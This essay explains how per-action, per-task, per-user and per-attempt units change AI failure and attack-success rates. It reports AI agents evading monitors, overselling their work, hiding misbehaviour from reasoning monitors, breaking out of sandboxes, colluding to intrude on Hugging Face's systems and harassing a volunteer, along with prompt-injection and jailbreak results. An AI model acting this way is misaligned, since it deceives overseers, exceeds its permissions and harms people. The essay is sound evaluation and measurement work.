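Many evaluators record only whether a run contained a failure. In their paper on *RATION*, a security system for agents, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) define a *task execution* as everything the agent does from receiving the request until the task ends. Their attack success rate is the share of attacked executions in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. An execution counts once whether it contains one harmful call or 20.

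One reason for this rule is that a run may be harmful even if no single action in it is, as in the data leaks that Dhodapkar and Pishori modeled. Du and colleagues describe an agent allowed to restart a service. Each restart is acceptable, but if planted text induces the agent to restart the service repeatedly, nobody can use the service. RATION therefore keeps running totals of tool calls, calls that change something and text processed, and intervenes when a total exceeds the 95th percentile for similar harmless tasks. It also enforces limits taken from the user's request. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the full system reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%.

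The other reason is that failures in the same run tend to cluster, so they aren't independent evidence about the agent. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), a method for deciding when to accept an agent's work, avoids this problem by treating each complete trajectory as a single observation. Its guarantee holds however strongly the actions within a trajectory depend on each other, but it requires past and future trajectories to be exchangeable, which means roughly that the new ones come from the same mixture of tasks and conditions as the old ones.

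Counting a run once discards information about how severe its violations were. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recovers part of this information by reporting both the share of tasks without a violation and the average severity of the worst violation in each remaining task. A serious violation then counts more than a minor one, but 20 minor violations in a task still count the same as one.

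A count of failed runs also depends on how much of each run the graders inspect. An agent may retrieve the wrong document or trust a faulty tool and still produce an answer that looks right. Opoku and Banahene show that, among the runs a system accepts,

share with any failure = share with a visibly wrong answer + share with an acceptable answer but an earlier failure.

If 100 accepted runs include three with wrong answers and eight others that relied on a faulty tool result, checking only the answers gives a failure rate of 3%, while checking the full runs gives 11%. A stricter standard for answers will remove the other eight runs only if the problem is visible in their answers.

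In some tests, this hidden share may be zero. *AgentEval* checked 30 completed runs in two ways. When the check covered only whether the agent had reached its goal, 23 runs passed and seven failed. When it also covered whether the agent had followed the rules along the way, the same 23 runs passed, two failed and five remained undecided for lack of information. The fuller check found no violations in the successful runs, but it reduced the share of definite failures from 23% to 7%.

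### Rates per session in real coding work

In August 2026, the research organization Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which reports how often two behaviors occurred in about 8,600 sessions of real use of coding agents. Some sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat, and the rest came from Transluce's own staff and systems. *Monitor evasion* means the agent weakens a monitoring or review process without the user's permission. *Overselling* means the agent makes misleading or overconfident claims about its work.

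| Severe behavior | Public sessions | Transluce's sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The public figures correspond to roughly 95 and 86 sessions. Because one session can contain both behaviors, the share of sessions with at least one is between about 1.9% and 3.7%.

For each behavior, Zhang's team had Claude Fable turn an informal description and some annotated examples into a detailed rubric, which the team reviewed and partly rewrote by hand. A language model then read each transcript and judged whether the behavior was present, whether the decision was a close call and whether the case was severe. To count as severe, a case had to be flagrant (blatant and persistent, or showing signs of malicious intent) or have serious consequences, such as a destructive change that is hard to reverse. The team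 took particular care to avoid false positives among severe cases, so the judge models probably missed some real ones.

The unit is a session, so repeated evasion in one session counts at most once. Repetition can still affect the rate because the definition of severity makes persistent misbehavior more likely to qualify as flagrant.

Zhang warns against using the results to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random part of the data. A model that people choose for long and difficult jobs could look worse than one they use for small corrections, even if both would behave identically on the same job. The difference between the public sessions and Transluce's own could likewise reflect the tasks, the users, the models, the length of the sessions or all of these.

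### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks

OpenAI avoided the problem of unequal tasks by giving GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same ones. In its deployment simulation, both models wrote a new final turn for each of 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI staff's use of Codex. A monitor then read each model's reasoning and graded any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behavior that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

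Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), 53% fewer than Sol's 73 (0.135%). Neither received a flag at level 4. Milder flags, at levels 1 and 2, were far more common and fell proportionally less, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra. Because there were so few serious flags, the 53% reduction is uncertain. If the flags are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 69%.

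OpenAI at one point describes the result as 53% fewer severe *actions*, but the percentages are shares of tasks, and each task is sampled as one turn that may contain many tool calls. For events this rare, the rate per task is close to the rate per action multiplied by the average number of actions per task. The rate per action therefore fell by 53% only if both models made the same number of calls. If Astra made 47% as many calls as Sol, the two models would have the same rate per action, and the improvement would come entirely from making fewer calls. If Astra made twice as many calls, its rate per action would be 77% lower.

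The monitor can also miss misbehavior, so the number of flags may differ from the number of misbehaviors. OpenAI's own tests found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal misbehavior in its reasoning, so part of the reduction could come from missed detections. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of trajectories, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding the tasks where either model showed this awareness gave a similar reduction of 57%, but this check can't exclude tasks where a model was aware of being tested and didn't express it in its reasoning.

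OpenAI's monitoring used a different unit, the *context summary*. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its record into a summary and continues from there. OpenAI reported faulty instructions in 2.15% of the monitored summaries in one case and 0.27% in another. A trajectory may have several summaries. If each had ten, the 2.15% rate could mean that anywhere from 2.15% to 21.5% of trajectories contained a fault, and the 0.27% rate could mean 0.27% to 2.7%. The true shares are probably well below the upper limits, because an instruction in one summary can easily pass into the next, so faults probably cluster in the same trajectories.

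### Several runs as one unit

Evaluators sometimes run an agent on the same task k times and treat the group as one unit. As the first section explained, pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If p is the success rate on a particular task and the runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

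The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. Three agents that each succeed in 80% of single runs can have very different scores over five runs:

| Agent | One run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the others | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks, half the time on the others | 80% | 99% | 61% |
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 80% | over 99.9% | 33% |

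The third agent is best by pass@5 and worst by pass^5. Among agents with the same average success rate, one whose success rate varies more between tasks has a lower pass@k and a higher pass^k, just as clustering of failures lowers the share of trajectories with a failure.

pass@k makes sense when someone can recognize a good result and discard the others at little cost, for example when reliable tests exist for a piece of code. It is a poor measure for an agent that issues refunds, because every run takes effect. For safety, pass^k is usually the relevant measure. If "success" means that a run does no harm, the chance of at least one harmful run in k is 1 − pass^k, and four harmless runs don't undo the damage from the fifth.

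Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general research tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. To measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails, they take its success rate p on each task and average

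(2p − 1)²

over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent whose results were coin flips would still average 0.2, because five flips sometimes agree by chance.

By this measure, consistency was low for all the models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary by the same group, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. That score also covers robustness and how well agents predict their own success. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

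Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more. Part of the effect may come from the formula, which gives a model that always fails the same perfect consistency score as one that always succeeds. The study also tested only one agent setup per benchmark, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest available.

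The repeated runs also show that the number of actions is unstable. The agents tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used on the same task varied widely, especially on GAIA. Evaluators therefore need to record the number of actions in each run, because an average isn't enough to convert a rate per run into a rate per action.

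## How do rates per message relate to the number of people affected?

Ten failures can affect ten people once each or one person ten times, so a rate per message doesn't show how many people were affected. Converting it to a rate per user also requires the number of messages per person and some idea of how the failures cluster among users. Developers can check the conversion only when they have both rates for the same kind of failure.

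OpenAI published such pairs in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. They measure how often users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or of unusual attachment to ChatGPT, regardless of how ChatGPT replied, so they are not failure rates for the model. They are useful here because both denominators are public. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* converted the percentages into numbers of people and messages, using 800 million weekly users and 18 billion weekly messages. The last column divides one number by the other.

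| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages | People per week | Messages per week | Flagged messages per affected user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 1.8 million | 3.2 |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 5.4 million | 4.5 |

These totals imply about 22 messages per user per week. If every user sent that many and each message had an independent 0.01% chance of showing signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.22% of users would have shown such signs, three times the reported share. For emotional attachment, the same calculation gives 0.67% of users, compared with the reported 0.15%.

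The inputs are rough. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure of 18 billion messages for July 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users who sent about 26 messages each. Using 26 raises the last column to 3.7 and 5.1. Rounding matters more, because a published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, which means the 3.2 could be anything from 1.5 to 5.2. But even at 0.005%, the prediction under independence would be 0.11% of users, so rounding alone can't explain the gap.

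OpenAI's suicide figures can't be used to calculate messages per affected user because the two figures use different criteria. The user figure, 0.15%, covers conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The message figure, 0.05%, is broader and covers explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Dividing nine million messages by 1.2 million people gives 7.5 messages per person, but an unknown number of those messages came from people outside the 1.2 million. Gizmodo's article treats the two figures as if they described the same group.

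The article also adds the three user percentages, for a total of nearly three million people. OpenAI notes that some users show more than one kind of sign, so the number of distinct people could be as low as 1.2 million.

Estimating model failures from users' states would require knowing how often ChatGPT replied badly. OpenAI reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%, but not how common they were in ordinary use. If ChatGPT replied badly to 5% of the 1.8 million messages with signs of psychosis or mania, it would give 90,000 bad replies a week. These would reach 90,000 people if nobody received more than one, but only about 28,000 if the people affected received an average of 3.2 each.

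### Clustering and unequal use

Somebody in a manic episode is likely to send several messages that show it, so flagged messages tend to come from the same people. Unequal use can also reduce the share of people affected, because a heavy user with ten flagged messages counts only once.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a different study also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The average was 162 conversations per person, but the median was 60, and the middle half of users ranged from 15 to 193. If each conversation independently had a 0.1% chance of failing, a user with 162 conversations would have a 15% chance of at least one failure, and a user with 60 would have a 6% chance. The volunteers were online gig workers who had used ChatGPT for different lengths of time, so use in a single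 week across all users may be more or less unequal.

For rare events, however, unequal use has almost no effect by itself. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's users sent half of all messages, or more than 1,100 each per week. If 0.01% of messages were flagged, independently of one another, the share of users affected would fall only from 0.225% to 0.219%, because about 90% of the heavy users would still have no flagged messages. Almost all of the gap between 0.22% and 0.07% must therefore come from flagged messages being concentrated among the same people, or from errors in the figures.

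Unequal use matters much more for common events. According to eMarketer's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly*, which draws on OpenAI's data, more than 5% of messages concern health, and one in four regular users ask about it each week. These figures measure a topic, not a failure. If messages were independent and each user sent about 22 a week, 68% of users would ask about health in a given week. If 1% of users sent half of all messages, that share would fall to 45%. Clustering could explain the rest of the gap, since a person with a new diagnosis probably asks several questions. The comparison is loose because "regular" users may not be the same group as weekly users.

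Heavy use and distress can also go together. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial in which participants who spent the most time with ChatGPT became more emotionally dependent on it and socialized less. This association doesn't show which came first, but it suggests that people who show signs of attachment send more messages than the average user. For someone who sends 22 messages a week, 4.5 flagged messages are a fifth of the total, but for someone who sends 100, they are less than a twentieth.

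False positives can inflate the share of users flagged more than the share of messages flagged. OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch more of the true cases. Suppose its classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, scattered at random across users. Those errors would make up a tenth of the 0.01% of messages flagged for psychosis or mania. They would also put a false flag on about 0.022% of users, which is nearly a third of the reported 0.07%. The same classifier can therefore be fairly accurate per message but much less accurate per user, because true cases cluster in the same users and false positives mostly don't.

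### Days, weeks and years

If everybody uses the product every day, the share of users affected in a week is higher than the share affected in a day. The weekly share can be lower when some people use it less often, because developers usually count only active users. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a week adds one user-day and one user-week, while a daily user adds seven user-days and one user-week, so daily users count for more in the daily share.

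Suppose a product has 100 users in a week, of whom ten use it every day and 90 use it on one day each. That makes 160 user-days. If one daily user has a failure every day, the rate is 7/160, or 4.4%, per user-day, but only 1% per user-week. If seven of the occasional users have one failure each, the rate per user-day is still 4.4%, but the rate per user-week is 7%. In general, if D is the share of active user-days with a failure and a is the average number of active days per weekly user, the share W of user-weeks with a failure lies within

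aD/7 ≤ W ≤ aD.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot on more days also held more conversations per day and sent more messages per conversation. They also appeared to complete more of their tasks, so they may have had more opportunities for failure but a lower failure rate at each one. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the same measures of activity jumped between users active on one day and those active on two or more, but didn't keep rising with additional days.

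Exposure per person also changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users send 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than at the start. If a rare failure has a constant rate per message and occurs independently across messages, the risk per user-day rises by about half over that period.

Extending a weekly figure to a year leaves far more room for error. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and 29 million if a different 560,000 did each week. The true total must be somewhere between, because some episodes last longer than a week and few people have one all year. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing how many of the people flagged in one week had also been flagged the week before.

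### From one agent to a fleet

For a company that runs many copies of an agent, the calculation is the same as for several runs of one agent. If each of N agents has a chance F of failing in some period, such as a day, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − F)^N under independence, and otherwise lies between F and the smaller of NF and 1. The expected number of failing agents is NF in every case. For a fleet of 1,000 agents that each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, that is one agent per day on average, but the days can look very different:

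| How the agents fail | At least one failure in a day | At least 100 failures in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | practically never |
| Half of each agent's risk comes from a cause that hits all agents at once | 39% | 0.05% |
| Always together | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The fleet whose agents always fail together looks safest in the middle column because it has failures on only one day in 1,000, but on that day all 1,000 agents fail. A company that deals with failures one at a time might prefer independent failures, which a small support team can handle, to a rare day on which every customer's agent deletes files. The chance of at least one failure is therefore a poor summary of a fleet's risk without the number of failures on a bad day.

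Copies of one model can fail together for several reasons. They have the same weights, so an instruction that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others, and a faulty update reaches all of them at once. They often run in the same environment, where one wrongly set permission exposes every agent. They may also receive the same impossible task. Bouke doesn't estimate how strong these effects are.

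When agents communicate, the number of failures also depends on the unit, because many agents can take part in one incident. Bouke's record of 22 incidents includes seven with several agents, and in all seven the agents improvised a shared channel that nobody had meant to provide. In the largest, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents used the channel and about 700 took part in the intrusion. OpenAI blamed impossible tasks, the models' persistence and their messages to one another. Bouke's record counts the intrusion as one incident, but counting by agent would give about 700 failures.

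N communicating agents, each with a budget of K attempts, may be equivalent to one agent with a budget of NK. Bouke accepts this only as a hypothesis to test, because sharing information may itself make agents more likely to finish, stop or break out. The test would compare communicating agents with isolated ones that have the same total budget.

### Incident counts without a denominator

Outsiders rarely know how many agents are running or how many messages people send. What they can count is public reports, and that number is the product of three others:

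reports = amount of use × failures per unit of use × share of failures that people report.

A rising count of failures could come from any of the three, though growth in use alone can account for a large increase. Chatterji and colleagues put daily messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans at 451 million in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a year later, so a failure with a constant rate per message would have happened 5.8 times as often. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), weekly users grew from about 400 million in February 2025 to nearly a billion in mid-2026. If the share of users affected stayed the same, the number of people affected would have grown to about two and a half times what it was.

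The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, counts reports of AI *scheming* (covertly pursuing goals that users or developers didn't intend) and of related behavior such as ignoring instructions. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts about AI misbehavior that included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. A language model scored the evidence in each promising post from 0 to 9, and the researchers merged posts about the same event. They found 698 incidents between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026 that scored at least 5. About three quarters scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182.

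| | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The last two rows, an attempt at a denominator, make it unlikely that the increase came only from people complaining more about AI in general. But they measure how much people talk about AI, not how much they use it, and several popular agents and agent frameworks came out during those five months. If agent use tripled and users became 64% more likely to post good evidence of a failure, the count would have risen 4.9 times with no change in the agents' behavior. If use only doubled and posting habits stayed the same, failures per unit of use would have risen about 2.5 times. The data can't distinguish these cases, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge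 that they don't know in how many interactions a model could have schemed but didn't.

Reports can also lag behind use. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that the number of posts on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum didn't rise with its number of subscribers. The median contributor had posted once. On a forum like that, the number of complaints could stay flat even if failures increased a lot.

Most failures probably never reach a public forum. Employees may be unable to share their company's transcripts, and many users won't notice them. Transluce, which examined whole sessions instead of relying on complaints, found about 95 severe cases of monitor evasion in fewer than 5,000 public coding sessions. That is nearly a third of the Observatory's worldwide total for its busiest month, although the two projects define their cases differently.

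Even without a denominator, a single well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen outside the laboratory. In one of the Observatory's cases, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and published a blog post attacking the volunteer who rejected it. Counts without a denominator can also reveal new kinds of failure and sudden spikes that deserve investigation. They can't show whether one model is safer than another, because people will report more failures of the more popular model even if both fail equally often.

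The share of serious cases in a collection is also hard to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, and labels them as reports, not verified events. A language model rated 121 (3.4%) as severe and 1,468 (40.7%) as negligible, or about 12 negligible cases for each severe one. But the 3.4% is a share of reports, and people are more likely to report a lost database than a needless edit. If users reported one in ten severe failures and one in 1,000 negligible ones, there would actually be about 1,200 negligible failures for each severe one.

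One report can have several labels, so the category counts add up to 4,902, more than the number of reports. Despite the collection's name, only 217 reports (6%) have the label "reward hacking". The accompanying essay, also called *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, uses the term much more broadly and warns that such behavior will become more common and more severe as agents spread. It cites a forecast that the share of business applications with built-in agents will rise from under 5% to 40% within a year. That would increase the number of applications with agents at least eightfold, and incidents could increase by a similar factor even if the failure rate stayed the same.

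The number of incidents in a collection can depend more on its inclusion rule than on anything the agents do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Bouke's collection has 22 incidents, the Observatory's has 698, and the collection of user reports has 3,607, so the largest total is more than 160 times the smallest.

Even the direction of a trend can depend on the denominator. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks news coverage, notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The Observatory's incidents rose as a share of posts about scheming, from 0.21% to 0.61%. Neither trend measures a change in the failure rate, because news articles and posts are not opportunities for an AI system to fail. Developers have the logs needed to count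 those opportunities. They can publish the resulting rates without releasing private conversations, as OpenAI's Deployment Simulation does with its rates per 100,000 turns.

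## How can the choice of unit change which system looks safer?

Suppose agent A fails on 0.05% of its actions and takes 400 actions per task, while agent B fails on 0.1% of its actions and takes 100. A fails half as often per action but takes four times as many actions. If failures are independent, 18.1% of A's tasks contain a failure, compared with 9.5% of B's. A would match B if it needed only 200 actions per task.

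The ranking can change again when the failure rate accounts for the amount of finished work. Suppose both agents receive the same 100 tasks. A completes 80, which would have taken people 160 hours. B completes 60, mostly short ones, which would have taken people 60 hours. A run can complete its task and still contain a failure, such as a deleted file.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Looks safer |
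|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 1,000 actions | 0.5 | 1 | A |
| Runs with a failure, per 100 tasks attempted | 18.1 | 9.5 | B |
| Runs with a failure, per 100 tasks completed | 22.7 | 15.9 | B |
| Runs with a failure, per 100 hours of human work replaced | 11.3 | 15.9 | A |

The rate per action suits someone who checks each of the agent's steps and wants to know how many bad ones to expect. A manager about to hand over a job needs the rate per attempted task. The rate per completed task also includes damage from runs that didn't finish the job, so it suits an organization that must finish a fixed number of jobs. The rate per hour of human work replaced relates damage to labor saved and allows comparison with how often people make the same mistake. It is also the easiest of the four to inflate or deflate, because it depends on an estimate of how long the work would have taken a person.

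### Better agents get longer tasks

A more capable agent often needs fewer actions for a job that an older agent could already do, because it makes fewer mistakes along the way. People then give it jobs they would never have given the older one.

Suppose B's successor fails on 0.05% of its actions and needs 50 actions where B needed 100. On the old tasks, the share of runs that contain a failure falls from 9.5% to 2.5%. But half of the successor's runs are now new tasks that take 2,000 actions each, and 63% of those contain a failure. Overall, 33% of its runs contain a failure, more than three times B's 9.5%, even though it is safer than B on every task that B could do. An average over all runs doesn't distinguish a less reliable agent from one that is doing longer tasks.

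The tasks that frontier models can do are quickly getting longer. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves a clear majority of a set of research tasks that each represent about a month of academic work. In a separate exercise, expert teams worked on scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. If one submission in 100 contained a harmful mistake with either model, the two would be equally safe per submission, but Mythos 5.2 would have 44% fewer harmful mistakes per working day replaced.

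### GPT-6 Astra's robustness figures

OpenAI measures GPT-6 Astra's resistance to attack in several units. In its own test of prompt injection through third-party content, OpenAI averages over individual queries to the model. Astra withstood 99.79% of them, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. For *jailbreaks*, in which an attacker tries to get forbidden help out of a model, OpenAI allows the attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all n. On Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, OpenAI reports the chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario succeeds, which was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

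Astra's failure rate is 0.21% on one prompt injection test and 8.5% on another. The difference in units can't explain the whole gap. If one query is one attempt, 15 attempts at a 0.21% success rate would produce at least one success no more than 3.2% of the time, however the successes cluster. To reach 8.5%, Gray Swan's attacks must have succeeded on at least 0.57% of attempts on average, nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's own test. The attacks, the scenarios or the safeguards must also have differed.

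The jailbreak score is even further from a rate per query. If a model has a 99% chance of withstanding each attack, independently of the others, it has only a 37% chance of withstanding all 100 attacks in a series. Grading errors also accumulate, as they do over the claims in an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) notes that with a large attacker budget, the grader also has to be right about every attack.

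Other developers report rates in other units. Anthropic publishes success rates by scenario after a given number of attempts. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also reports a bug bounty, in which people competed for prizes by attacking models whose names they didn't know. They succeeded with 0.19% of unique attacks on Sonnet 5. That rate is close to Astra's 0.21% per query, but one figure comes from human experts and the other from OpenAI's automated attacker. The bounty rules also allowed each person at most one successful attack per scenario and model, which limits the numerator.

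To rank these models, evaluators would have to run the same attacks on both, with the same number of attempts, and report each system's safeguards. They would also have to publish a record of each attempt, giving the scenario, its place in the series, the number of queries and the result. Anyone could then calculate the rate per query, per attempt or per scenario for any limit on queries or attempts.

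The Gray Swan benchmark comes closest to this. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks and Anthropic used 1,804, all from the competitions in the first half of 2026. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. A gap that wide probably reflects a real difference between the deployed systems, but not necessarily between the models alone, because in 23% of the runs Anthropic's safety classifiers had passed Fable 5.1's request to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

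### Reversals within one test

For its tests with 200 automated attacks per scenario, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. A system that looks safer by one measure doesn't always look safer by the other. All the results below are for models with extended reasoning on.

| Test | System | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
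|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 6 of 14 |
| Computer use, with safeguards | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.21% | 9 of 14 |
| Coding, with safeguards | Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Computer use, later test, no safeguards | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |

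In the oddest case, adding safeguards to Sonnet 4.6 halved the share of successful attempts, but the attacker broke three more scenarios. Safeguards that only block attacks shouldn't make a resistant scenario vulnerable, so chance is the most likely explanation. The other reversals each depend on a single scenario. Anthropic says the per-attempt difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 (two successes versus five in 2,800) is indistinguishable from noise. These tables show how easily the ranking can change, but they don't establish that any of these models is safer by one unit and more dangerous by the other.

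Allowing many attempts can also hide real differences between models. Against a stronger version of the coding attacker, and without safeguards, 19% of attempts succeeded on Sonnet 5, 57% on Fable 5.1 and 91% on Opus 5. But the attacker broke 36, 38 and 40 of the 40 scenarios, respectively, because 200 attempts were enough to succeed in almost any of them. The difference between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 is therefore nearly fivefold for someone worried about a single malicious email, but almost disappears for someone facing an attacker who can keep trying indefinitely.

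### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

Two rates with the same unit may not be comparable if the units come from different populations. Fable 5.1's attack success rate *per attempt* was 0.07% on the Gray Swan benchmark and 57% against the stronger coding attacker, about 800 times as high. In the coding test, every successful attack came through the older model that answered some of the requests.

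Small changes to a test can matter nearly as much. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in two of 500 (0.4%).

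OpenAI's main safety tables use "challenging prompts", which it built around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns in both the Astra and GPT-5.5 Instant cards that the resulting error rates don't represent average traffic. On prompts about gore, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.703, so about 30% of its answers broke OpenAI's policy. That figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would get such an answer.

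Choosing prompts this way can also distort a ranking. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 200 of the same 10,000 ordinary prompts, and both fail on 50 of them. The two models are equally safe in ordinary use. But if the developer builds a test from the old model's 200 failures, the old model fails all of it and the new one fails a quarter. A test built from the new model's failures would give the opposite result.

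OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol does poorly partly because the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that hadn't supplied any of Astra's training data. This tests whether Astra's training generalizes, but older models are still at a disadvantage. Anthropic's Gray Swan comparison now excludes any model that the competitors had targeted.

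The bias can make a bad result more convincing. GPT-5.5 Instant scored significantly lower on gore than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, which scored 0.867. If the predecessor's failures helped shape the test, the test should have favored the newer model, so the decline is hard to dismiss as an artifact of how the test cases were selected.

Turning a stress-test result into an ordinary failure rate requires knowing how often the stressful situation occurs. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to contain the agent. Most could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

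If one ordinary task in 1,000 posed such a temptation, and the models behaved as they did in the test, Mythos 5.2 would break out on about 3 tasks in 100,000 and Mythos 5 on 39. Users would have to give Mythos 5.2 nearly 13 times as many tempting tasks to cancel its advantage. That is conceivable if it receives much harder work, but there is no public data on how often such tasks arise. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so it may behave differently in real use.

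OpenAI makes a cruder conversion in one test of gender bias. It considers the prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides each model's result by ten, which gives 0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant. This can't change the models' order, and it gives the right level for each model only if hard prompts increase bias by the same factor in all of them.

### How to make the comparison fairer

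The simplest remedy is to give both systems the same tasks, tools, instructions and budget, as OpenAI did when it compared Astra and Sol on past Codex tasks. The instructions matter as much as the tasks. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harmful outcomes slightly less often than GPT-5.6 Luna when neither had a policy on when to ask for approval (18.8% against 19.7%), but slightly more often when both had one (8.0% against 7.2%). But a matched comparison covers only the tasks in it, so it misses the longer jobs that people will give the stronger system.

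The action budget can also change which system looks safer. If evaluators stop agents A and B after 100 actions, 4.9% of A's runs and 9.5% of B's contain a failure, so A looks safer, although it hasn't finished any tasks. At 200 actions, both are at 9.5%. At 400, A has reached 18.1%, while B, which finished much earlier, is still at 9.5%. A cumulative incidence curve shows all three results, while a single point shows only the result at the chosen budget. The curve is reliable only if any runs that evaluators cut off early resemble those that continued.

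*Standardization* helps when two systems have done different mixes of work. The evaluator calculates a failure rate for each kind of task and averages these rates with the same weights for both systems:

standardized rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …,

where r₁ is a system's failure rate on the first kind of task and w₁ is that kind's share of the common mix.

The bug bounty shows why the weights matter. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied overall, with 0.19% of attacks succeeding against each. But the rates in coding were 0.10% for Sonnet 5 and 0.41% for Opus 4.8, and in tool use they were 0.35% and zero. In computer use, both were at 0.07%. Leaving that category out, two organizations that face different attacks should reach opposite conclusions:

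| Mix of attacks | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% coding, 20% tool use | 0.15% | 0.33% |
| 20% coding, 80% tool use | 0.30% | 0.08% |

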